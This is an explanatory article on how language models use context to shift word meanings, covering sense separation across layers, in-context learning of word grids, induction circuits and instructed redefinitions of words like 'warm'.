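In "Her personality is warm, and the colour that suits it is", "warm" means friendly and has nothing to do with temperature. The third row shows what happens if the context removes the temperature meaning. The fire and ice entries both become −0.13, so neither colour has an advantage. A real model would probably still give one colour a higher probability, since friendliness may have its own colour associations, but four entries are too few to represent them.

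The last row is an override. Hotter stars are bluer, so the right answer to "Compared with the Sun, the colour of a warmer star is more" is "blue". In the invented example, the context leads to this answer by giving "warm" the same fire and ice entries as "cold". That would be a strange way for a real model to represent a warm star. It seems more likely that the vector still represents a high temperature and that a feed-forward network separately pushes the answer towards blue when the prompt is about stars.

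Both mechanisms could give red a probability of 0.24, so the colour alone doesn't distinguish them. Asking the model whether the star is hotter or cooler than the Sun could help. If the context had turned "warm" into "cold", the model should also tend to answer that the star is cooler.

### When the revealing word comes later

In "a warm personality", a left-to-right model can't use "personality" to clarify the meaning of "warm" in the vector at "warm", because "personality" comes later. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a limitation of the architecture. The model can still get the meaning right, because the vector at "personality" can use information from "warm", and the vector at the last token can use information from both words.

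If two prompts begin with the same words and continue with "warm personality" and "warm bath", their contextual vectors at "warm" are identical in every layer. A researcher who compared only those vectors would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two senses. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can measure at a later token or put the revealing word first, as in "her personality is warm".

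Another solution is to give the model the text twice. Each token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, including words that come later in the text. Springer and colleagues took their vectors from the second copy and improved scores on MTEB, a collection of tests for text embeddings, by more than 9% without further training. After they trained the models for the task, the gain was about 0.7%. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that each additional repetition helps when the task is to label individual tokens.

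*For What Reason?* (2026) provides causal evidence that the effect of a word moves to later positions. In its test sentences, the choice between "so" and "yet" determines whether "able" or "unable" should follow. Using a technique called activation patching, the researchers saved a LLaMA model's internal activity at a single position in one sentence and inserted it into a run on the opposite sentence. At "so" or "yet", this changed the model's output when done in the early to middle attention layers. At the final token, it changed the output when done in later middle layers, and the decision flipped at around layer 15.

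The same should be true of "The colour that goes with warm is". Changing the vector at "warm" should affect the answer only if the change is made before later layers have passed the word's information on to "is". A later edit might do nothing, even if the word matters a great deal.

### How context puts "May" among the months

"May" is a month, but the word can also express permission or possibility. Gemma 2 2B arranges its vectors for the months in a circle, and Karkada and colleagues checked where "May" lies in each layer. When they gave the model only the name of a month, the vector for "May" was out of place in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded from layer to layer.

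The two results fit the account of attention above. When "May" appears alone, the model has no earlier words to draw on, so more layers don't help. In the longer prompt, it can draw on "month" and "year". The comparison doesn't identify which attention heads are responsible, and Karkada and colleagues did not test whether the model's answers depend on the change. Their theory does not yet explain how context repairs the circle.

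### Heads that connect a word to its cue

In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott looked for the attention heads that use surrounding words to tell a word's senses apart. They used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which one earlier word reveals whether the lamb is food or an animal. People had rated how closely related the two uses of each word were. Rivière and Trott measured how well a model told the senses apart by how well the cosine distances between the word's two vectors predicted these ratings.

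In tests of the Pythia models, a family of open models all trained on the same data, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. They explained 52% for a model with 410 million parameters and 60% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with a human benchmark of 64%.

In the smallest model, one head in the third layer gave the revealing word an average weight of 0.76. This head mainly attended to whichever word came immediately before, so the high average doesn't show that it tells senses apart. In "friendly sort of lamb", it gave most of its weight to "of", while a second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the revealing word at a distance, and a few did so whether that word was a noun, a verb or an adjective.

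Rivière and Trott then set the query and key matrices of the chosen heads to zero. This makes every attention score zero, so each head gives all positions the same weight. In the smallest model, this reduced performance by about a fifth, on top of the loss from disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling six heads had a very small effect on average and none in the layer that predicted the ratings best.

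The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smallest, and several of them probably do overlapping work. If many heads carry information from "colour" to "warm", disabling one of them may hardly change the answer, even if that head contributes to it.

### Which layers separate the senses

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the senses of ambiguous words layer by layer. It covers homonyms, such as "bank", and words that have gained a newer sense, such as "mouse". The example closest to "warm" is "cool", which appears in one sentence about the evening air and another about a new phone.

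They measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, between a word's vectors in two contexts. In a separate experiment, they used activation patching on pairs such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They inserted the word's vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence it came from. The results for homonyms were:

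| Model | Distance between senses in early, middle and late layers | Matching predictions after a swap in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

The distances were largest in the middle layers and then shrank, while the effect of swapping the vectors kept growing. The results were much the same for words with a newer sense. In Llama, the distances were far larger than those for words that had only changed position in a sentence, as "cat" does between "the cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat".

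Swaps in the middle layers are the most informative. In early layers, 23 to 34% of predictions matched, but the swap may have done almost nothing, since the two sentences could already share up to 40% of their top predictions. In the last layers, a high figure is almost guaranteed, because the vector at a position after the final layer completely determines the prediction there. In the middle layers, the swap carried over about two thirds to four fifths of the predictions, even though many processing steps still followed.

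Two vectors can become more similar without their predictions becoming more similar. In the invented example, the vector for "warm" is (0.40, −0.67, −0.25, −0.25) after "colour" and (−0.67, 0.40, −0.25, −0.25) in the version for stars, and the cosine similarity between them is −0.56. If both vectors are given a fifth entry of 3, and every row of the output table a fifth entry of 0, the cosine rises to 0.88. All the scores stay the same, so red still has a probability of 0.76 in one case and 0.24 in the other. Scott and colleagues mention earlier work in which a few dimensions dominated the cosine in a similar way, though they did not establish that this explains their own results.

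A high cosine similarity between two uses of "warm" in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them alike. Middle layers are a better place to measure, but the best layer depends on the model. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models using 100 English and 100 Chinese homonyms, with ten sentences for each of a word's two senses. They measured how many degrees closer together uses of the same sense were than uses of different senses, after correcting for the similarity of random words.

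For English, the GPT-2 models separated word senses best in their higher layers, Qwen2.5 in its lower to middle layers, and the best Llama 3 model in a lower layer. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) had similarly found that Llama 2 encodes word meaning more strongly in its lower layers than in its higher ones.

Some models that read in both directions separated the senses better than much larger left-to-right ones. DeBERTa-v3-large, with 434 million parameters, separated them by 25 degrees, compared with 17 for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the difference probably comes from sentences where the word that reveals the meaning comes after the homonym. But reading in both directions isn't enough, since the two English RoBERTa models also do so and separated the senses by only 11 and 13 degrees.

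Models also differ in how much they depend on each layer. Scott and colleagues set the running vectors to zero at one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing the vectors at an early layer removed nearly all the difference between the senses, in both the vectors and the predictions. In Llama, the distances between the vectors fell by about 14% at most, but the difference between the predictions almost disappeared. The researchers found no clear reason in the models' designs for this contrast between models.

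### What the senses still have in common

The vectors for "warm" in "warm bath" and "warm welcome" still reflect that it is the same word, however well the layers separate the two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect in the feed-forward neurons of nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the neurons' activity for one word in two senses, such as "bank" for money and for a river, with the activity for two synonyms.

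In every model, the same word used in two senses produced more similar activity than two words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning. In GPT-2, this gap shrank with depth from 74% to 29% of the full range between the most and least similar pairs, but it never disappeared.

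Fewer than 1% of the neurons responded very differently to a word's two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa tested how important these neurons were in GPT-2 by replacing their activity with its average. For neurons tied to one sense, this raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons tied to the other sense, it raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with their own sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the first. The second result is less convincing, because doing the same to randomly chosen neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64.

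Raw cosines between contexts may therefore mostly reflect that the word "warm" is the same. It is more informative to compare "warm bath" with "warm welcome" and also with "hot bath" and "friendly welcome". If "warm" in "warm welcome" moves closer to "friendly" and further from "hot" across the layers, context is changing its sense.

### Vector arithmetic inside the layers

The invented example adds one vector for "colour" and another for temperature. Researchers knew from word2vec that adding and subtracting vectors can capture relations between words, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that transformers sometimes use a similar method to answer questions.

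The logit lens applies the output table to the running vector after each layer to show which word the model would output if it stopped there. When GPT-2 Medium was prompted for the capital of Poland, the top word after layer 18 was "Poland". In layer 19, the feed-forward network added a vector that changed the top word to "Warsaw".

Merullo and colleagues then replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last few layers with that added vector and ran the model on a meaningless prompt, which repeated "table mug free China" and gave no hint that capitals were relevant. The model's top prediction changed from "China" to "Beijing". The vector therefore seemed to represent the relation "capital of" and not just the answer "Warsaw".

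Across all the countries tested, adding the vector raised the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and put it first 21% of the time. For two other tasks, the added vectors put the right word first 54% of the time when capitalising a word and 8% of the time when forming a past tense.

The method also worked only for one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals. Colours are not one-to-one, because "warm", "fire" and "blood" can all lead to "red". The model may need a feed-forward network that responds to the particular word, like the neuron in the example, rather than one vector that turns any word into its colour.

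Feucht and colleagues studied why such arithmetic often fails on a model's contextual vectors. In Llama-2-7b, they tested examples such as whether Athens − Greece + China is closer to Beijing than to any other candidate word. The raw vectors gave the right answer 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first multiplied the vectors by the combined value and output matrices of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings.

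The raw vectors may contain much that has nothing to do with meaning, such as spelling and grammar. Arithmetic on word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, improved when it used heads that copy exact tokens rather than meaning. Similarly, comparing "warm" with "red" may work better on the part of the vector that meaning-copying heads use than on the whole vector.

Adding the same vector to every word can't produce opposites in both directions. If adding a vector turned "warm" into "cold", adding it again would have to turn "cold" back into "warm". This is only possible if the vector is zero, which would leave "warm" unchanged. A model that can name the opposite of either word must therefore use an operation that depends on the starting word.

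Merullo and colleagues also tested questions whose answers appeared in the prompt. Removing some of the feed-forward networks affected these questions much less than questions that required the model to recall a fact. They concluded that attention mainly copies answers from the prompt, while the feed-forward networks supply what the model learned in training. If a prompt states that warm rooms are blue, the model can copy "blue", even though its feed-forward networks may still make "red" more likely.

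## Giving a familiar word a new role through examples

A prompt can give a word a new role by repeatedly using it in a new way, without explaining the change. For example, the prompt might contain a paint catalogue that lists dozens of blue paints as "warm" and dozens of red ones as "cold". When a model picks up a pattern like this from the prompt, researchers call it in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, so the new role lasts only as long as the prompt.

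A model that continues the catalogue correctly may have changed how it represents "warm", or it may be repeating pairs it has already seen. The difference matters when a later question uses the word differently.

### Colour words with the wrong colours

An early study, *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022), gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a list of colour codes with their names, such as (255, 0, 0) for "red", and then asked for the name of a new code. The examples covered basic colours and shades of red, while the test included colours such as navy blue. To answer, a model had to combine the examples with what it had learned from text about how colour words relate.

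A model could also have memorised the codes from web pages. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. Every name then had a wrong code, but the colours kept their positions relative to each other. In a further version, they assigned the names to codes at random. They did the same with compass directions, which they showed as the position of a 1 in a grid of 0s. For names that were missing from the examples, GPT-3's first answer was correct this often:

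| | Usual meanings | Rotated meanings | Random meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |

GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated meanings as with the usual ones, so memorised codes can't explain much of its success. But its accuracy was low, and the scoring was generous ("red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red"). The GPT-2 models did no better on directions than random guessing among the eight.

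These results suggest that a model can shift the meanings of a whole group of related words together more easily than it can give each word an arbitrary meaning. Swapping both ends of the scale, so that "warm" means blue and "cold" means red, might therefore work better than changing "warm" alone.

### Sixteen words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), gave words roles unrelated to their usual meanings. The lead researcher is Core Francisco Park, not the Park who proposed the causal inner product. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. Each word's neighbours were the words directly above, below, left and right of it.

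They then took a random walk over the grid, moving from each word to a randomly chosen neighbour and writing down every word they reached. The prompt contained only this list and never mentioned a grid. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. For each word, the researchers averaged its contextual vectors from the most recent 50 tokens, then used principal component analysis to plot the averages in two dimensions. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. The middle was wider than the edges, which they attribute to how often each word appeared. A random walk visits the four inner words about twice as often as the corner words.

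Rings and hexagonal grids also appeared in the plots, and four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. In layer 6, their vectors were fairly close, as expected for two fruits. By about layer 26, they were at opposite ends of the plot, and a longer prompt made the separation clearer. The usual meanings therefore had more influence in early layers, and the new roles in later ones.

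To measure accuracy, Park and colleagues added up the probabilities the model gave to all valid next words. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then, after a certain amount of text, much faster. The amount of text needed to reach this point increased with the size of the grid, following a power law.

### Dirichlet energy

A two-dimensional plot of vectors with thousands of numbers can be misleading, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the vectors fit the grid. They used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

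energy = sum of ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² over all linked pairs of words i and j

Here h(i) is the average vector of word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. (Their formula counts each link twice, which only doubles the result.)

Suppose a prompt puts three words in a line, with "blue" between "warm" and "red". Before the model has read any examples, let the vectors be the invented ones from the beginning, warm = (3, 4), blue = (−4, 3) and red = (4, 3). After many examples, let them be warm = (−1, 7), blue = (−0.5, 6.5) and red = (0, 6). The squared distances are:

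| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| warm and blue (linked) | 50 | 0.5 |
| blue and red (linked) | 64 | 0.5 |
| warm and red (not linked) | 2 | 2 |
| Dirichlet energy | 114 | 1 |
| Energy as a share of all squared distances | 0.98 | 0.33 |

"Warm" and "red" are as far apart as before, but "blue" has moved to the exact midpoint between them.

The last row of the table shows the energy as a share of the sum of all squared distances, which corrects for size. The energy alone can fall for uninteresting reasons. Halving every vector would divide it by four without changing the arrangement, and making all three vectors identical would reduce it to zero. The share is 0.67 if all three words are equally far apart, and the lowest possible value for three words in a line is 0.33.

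In Llama, the energy fell as the walk got longer, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They suggest that the model does something similar to minimising the energy as it processes the prompt.

They also proved that if the vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the coordinates that mathematicians use to draw a graph on a page. For a ring, these are a cosine and a sine wave, like those that arrange the months in a circle. Llama's components had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 with the predicted coordinates for the grid and the ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal grid. The match is good, but processes other than energy minimisation could lead to the same arrangement.

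### Whether copying is enough

A model could solve the task without a map of the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so the model can repeat "bird" the next time "apple" comes up.

Park and colleagues compared Llama with a simple version of this strategy, which always succeeds if the current word has appeared before and always fails if it hasn't. With n equally likely words, the probability that a given word has appeared in a text of l words is

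1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 50 different words, this is 0.64 after 50 words of text and 0.87 after 100. If the model has to see a word twice before it can copy, the figures are 0.26 and 0.60. Neither curve has the sharp bend they found in Llama's accuracy, so they concluded that this kind of copying doesn't explain it.

However, this rules out only perfect copying after one or two occurrences. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that imperfect copying is enough. An induction circuit has two types of attention heads. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the words that followed them.

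The post repeats the grid experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and disables some of its 1,024 heads:

| Disabled heads | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| the 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| the 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| the 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing the 32 induction heads, which do the copying, cut the model's accuracy by more than half, so most of its accuracy depends on them. The grid in the plot survived, which suggests that a grid-like arrangement isn't enough for good predictions. Removing the 32 previous-token heads did make the grid disappear.

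The post also proposes an explanation for the grid. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads keep mixing neighbours' vectors into each other. To test this, the post starts with 16 random vectors and adds to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step makes the grid appear in the plot. All three vectors in the "after" column of the three-word example come from the same rule. For instance, adding the original vector for "blue" to the one for "warm" gives (3, 4) + (−4, 3) = (−1, 7), which is the new vector for "warm".

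On this account, the grid is a by-product of copying rather than a map that the model uses. There is strong evidence that copying explains the model's accuracy, but weaker evidence that it explains the shape of the vectors. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, yet the grid becomes visible only after many words, and the post doesn't explain the delay. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) puts a grid and a ring in competition in the same task and reports behaviour inconsistent with induction heads that count word pairs the same way whatever the graph.

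Park and colleagues also found some evidence that the arrangement affects the answer. They changed only the first two principal components of the last word's vector, to match those of another word on the grid. The top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. On the ring, the figures were 61% and 20%. But the two components might matter only because they help to identify the current word, which an induction head needs in order to look for earlier occurrences.

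### Reordering the days of the week

Most of the words on the grid were unrelated, so the new arrangement had little to displace. The days of the week are a harder case because language models already arrange them in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from it.

In layer 21, the two largest principal components still showed the usual order of the days of the week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. As the prompt got longer, the Dirichlet energy for the new ring fell in those two components.

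The model's answers changed more than its largest components did. At first, it predicted days according to the ordinary week. These predictions quickly became less common once the examples contradicted them, though some persisted longer. With enough examples, the model mostly followed the new order.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the new order skips every other day, so it runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. Each day's vector has four numbers. The first two place the day on a circle of radius 2 in the usual order, and the last two place it on a circle of radius 1 in the new order.

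| Pair | Cosine in the first two numbers | Cosine in the last two numbers | Cosine of the whole vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.90 | 0.32 |
| Monday, Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.05 |

Tuesday is closer to Monday than Wednesday is, measured by the cosine of the whole vectors. But Wednesday is closer when only the last two numbers are compared, so the model can follow the new order if a later layer uses only those numbers.

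The same could happen with "warm" after a long catalogue of blue paints. Its vector might stay close to the vector for "red" even though the model now answers "blue", so a high cosine similarity between the two doesn't show that an override has failed.

### Encoding a new role without using it

Conversely, the vectors sometimes contain the new structure but the model fails to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable if it helps cause the model's response, and inert if a researcher can read it from the vectors but the model doesn't use it.

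They tested three Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The words formed grids or lines of 16 or 25 words. As in the earlier work, the vectors generally came to match the grid or line after the models had read enough text.

Lepori and colleagues then changed only where the walk appeared. In the prefilled condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. A few formatting tokens separated the message from the reply. Across 1,000 random assignments of words, the models reliably chose a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition.

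The vectors matched the grid or line about equally well in both conditions, so they did not cause the problem, and longer walks did not solve it. Apparently a few intervening tokens were enough to make the structure much harder to use.

Another test, adaptive world modelling, required the models to use the structure for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. If "wing" was two steps below "city", one pair could be "city" and "wing". The model then had to apply the rule to a word that wasn't in the examples. It couldn't copy the answer from the walk, because words two steps apart are never next to each other there.

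The open models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for moves of one or two steps on the 4 × 4 grid, and simple guessing strategies would do only somewhat worse. For one-step moves, a model could score about 30% by picking any word that appeared next to the given one in the walk. For two-step moves, the six example pairs in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words and the test word is a thirteenth, so a model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time.

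The models could learn the rule itself. When the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, some scored above 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. Lepori and colleagues also found that, in the original prompt, the vectors of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the example pairs than in the walk, so part of the structure was missing where the model had to use it.

### Whether reasoning helps

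A model that can write out intermediate steps before answering might reconstruct the grid in words. Lepori and colleagues tested this with four leading reasoning models of 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 words or, for lines, 1,500 pairs of neighbours. The Gemini models could use up to 5,000 tokens for reasoning, and the GPT-5 models set the amount automatically.

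Some of these models did fairly well on lines with one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so applying the rule was not the problem. Both could also often tell that a walk came from a grid of a particular size. They sometimes failed at this even though the researchers accepted any answer that mentioned the right size, whether or not it placed any words correctly.

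Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when the researchers limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. Telling the models the size of the grid and the general form of the rule improved their accuracy, though not to 100%.

### Worked demonstrations from other grids

More recent work shows that adding solved demonstrations to the prompt can overcome much of the difficulty. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a similar two-step task, with names of fruits as the words. They put up to 32 demonstrations before the real question. Each had its own walk of 48 to 80 words, a set of example pairs and a solved question. The fruits were in different places each time, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier demonstration.

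Accuracy rose for all nine models tested. With 32 demonstrations and reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored over 80%. The poor results from 2025 are therefore not a fixed limit of language models. The demonstrations helped even when their graphs had a different shape from the one in the question.

The models improved partly by learning to rule out words that had already appeared in the example pairs. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys most of the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. GPT-6.1 Terra and the two other closed models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the grid. On the 4 × 4 grid, ruling out words leaves three candidates, and when models chose one of these three, they were right more often than the 33% expected by chance.

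Matsutani and colleagues also examined what changed inside Qwen3 models. They trained a simple classifier to identify neighbouring words from the vectors, and it worked about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the models had encoded the grid all along. They then removed the grid information from the vectors and compared the damage with that from removing an equal amount of unrelated information. The extra damage was greater with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The demonstrations had made the models use the grid more, though still only in part.

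Accuracy was much lower if the demonstrations contained only walks or only example pairs, or if the pairs followed no rule. Lepori and colleagues had tried a smaller version with three demonstrations that all used the same words in the same places, but it did not help. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

### How much context to give, and where to put it

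Teaching a structure through a random walk takes a lot of text. Llama's accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid was about 0.90 after a walk of 1,000 words, which crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 40 times. Larger structures need more text, and the right amount depends on the model. In the experiments by Lepori and colleagues, the vectors best matched the structure at lengths ranging from 100 to 1,600 (words for grids, pairs for lines). In one case, OLMo 2 learned a line of 16 words early, then lost it as the prompt grew. Testing several lengths is therefore safer than assuming that more examples are always better.

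The question should come directly after the examples and have the same form. For the paint catalogue, the prompt should end with an unfinished entry rather than a question in a new paragraph or message. Where the software allows it, the catalogue can go at the start of the model's reply, as in the prefilled condition.

If the question has to take a different form, the prompt should state the structure directly, for example with a short table of which colours count as warm. When that isn't possible, Matsutani and colleagues' results suggest adding several complete demonstrations, each with its own examples and a solved question of the same type. The model shouldn't be able to answer the last question by elimination.

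To test whether "warm" has taken on a new role, one can ask the model two questions after the same catalogue. The first is about another entry, such as the colour of a paint called "Warm Evening". The second uses the word differently, such as whether a room painted in the catalogue's warmest colour would look more like the sky or a brick wall. If the model gets only the first right, it may just be copying earlier entries.

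## Redefining a word by instruction

A prompt can also give a word a new role by stating it, as in "In this catalogue, 'warm' means blue". This takes far less text than teaching the role through examples. The best current models follow such a statement almost every time on short questions. In longer prompts, though, a later sentence can undo the definition. A model that never receives the definition usually gives no sign that anything is missing.

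### What one sentence of instruction does

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested redefinitions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. The study used all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, which included "hot", "cold" and "red" but not "warm". For each pair, the researchers told the model to interpret one word as if it were the other, then had it continue an unfinished sentence.

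For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and gave it "The cat chased the tiny gray". The figures are averages over all pairs:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Usual word ("mouse") | 18% | 2% |
| Instructed word ("letter") | 0% | 59% |

The same instruction didn't flip the probabilities in sentences about stamps and envelopes, where "letter" fits. This makes sense because the instruction provides no new word for an actual letter.

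The researchers told the model how to read "letter", not when to write it. In a smaller test with 56 pairs, they added "Do not change how you produce these words". The instructed word must still have had an average probability of at least 33%, because a later sentence lowered it by 33 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that a redefinition changes which word the model writes, but it doesn't show whether the redefinition changes how the model interprets the word.

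Someone who tells a model to read "warm" as "blue" probably wants it to answer "blue" when asked for the colour of a warm paint. But the model might also start calling the sky "warm".

### How a later sentence can reverse the instruction

Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the instruction and the unfinished sentence, without saying how it related to either. They distinguish four kinds of added sentence. In the invented examples below, the instruction is to read "warm" as "blue", and the sentence to complete is "On a cloudless day, the sky is".

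| Kind | Example | Effect on the choice of "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | The French flag is warm, white and red. | Almost none |
| Contradicting | Put on a coat to keep blue. | Reversed |
| Competing | The French flag is blue, white and red. | Reversed |
| Compatible | Put on a coat to keep warm. | Weakened |

The reinforcing sentence uses "warm" where "blue" belongs, which agrees with the instruction. The contradicting sentence instead uses "blue" where "warm" belongs, as if the instruction had been to read "blue" as "warm".

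Surprisingly, the competing sentence weakens the instruction more than the compatible one does, even though it is ordinary and doesn't mention "warm". The instruction has just made "warm" the model's word for the colour of the sky, and the competing sentence shows that "blue" is still used for that colour. The compatible sentence shows only that "warm" has kept its old meaning, and the word could have the new meaning as well.

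The reversals were large. In the test with 56 pairs, when the instruction was worded to apply "for the rest of this conversation", a contradicting sentence lowered the probability of the instructed word by 36 percentage points and raised that of the usual word by 50. A competing sentence lowered the first by 28 points and raised the second by 34. Compatible sentences had a less reliable effect. Across four alternative wordings, the average change in the instructed word's probability ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 5.

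Repetition could also be part of the explanation, though it seems too weak to be all of it. Models tend to reuse words that have just appeared, and both kinds of sentence that reverse the instruction contain the usual word, "blue". But with no redefinition in the prompt, an ordinary sentence containing the usual word raised its probability by only about 10 percentage points. After a redefinition, the usual word starts at 2% and the instructed word at 59%, so the usual word needs a much larger increase to become the more probable of the two. The experiment included no measurements inside the model that could show whether repetition contributes.

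The study covers one model, which had to answer without reasoning first. Many of the pairs, such as "truth" and "run", mix parts of speech, which nobody would do in a real prompt. Larger models may apply a redefinition more consistently.

Other work confirms that surrounding text can override an instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) pairs instructions with a series of earlier replies that followed a different pattern. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite this work as showing that enough contrary replies can override an instruction, though in their own experiment a single sentence did so.

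Language models do not always follow the latest instruction. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models two explicit instructions that contradicted each other. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first one only 23 to 63% of the time. At most 3% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged. A prompt with two definitions of "warm" will therefore usually get a confident answer based on one of them, and the user may not know which.

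### How well models follow a stated definition

Researchers first studied such conflicts with labelled examples rather than definitions. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped all the labels, so that good reviews counted as negative. Small models kept to the usual meanings, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the swap, so its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

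Larger models at first seemed to be worse than smaller ones at following a definition stated in the prompt. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, published 1,244 questions that redefine a familiar word or symbol. One redefines π as 462, and the model must choose whether its first digit is 4 or 3. In every series of models they tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The researchers suspected that larger models had learned the usual meanings too firmly. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, still found this pattern when they changed the values of physical constants and units of measure. The larger models were also more confident in their wrong answers.

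The best models have since overcome the problem, at least on the 2023 questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave them to three recent models:

| Model | Followed the stated definition |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0% |

When Wu and Xiao removed the definitions, both OpenAI models went back to the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions, so the definitions had changed nearly all of their answers. DeepSeek's result is much weaker than it looks, because guessing between two answers would give 50%.

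A worked example in the prompt may help a model that struggles. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that with one such example, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the tasks from the same project.

These questions are short and come right after the definition. They don't test whether a model still follows the definition after a page of ordinary text, so the 99.8% figure doesn't contradict the reversals in Qwen.

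### When the definition is missing

Software that answers questions about long documents often gives the model only a few passages that seem relevant, and these may not include a word's definition. In Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, the selected passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44% of the time.

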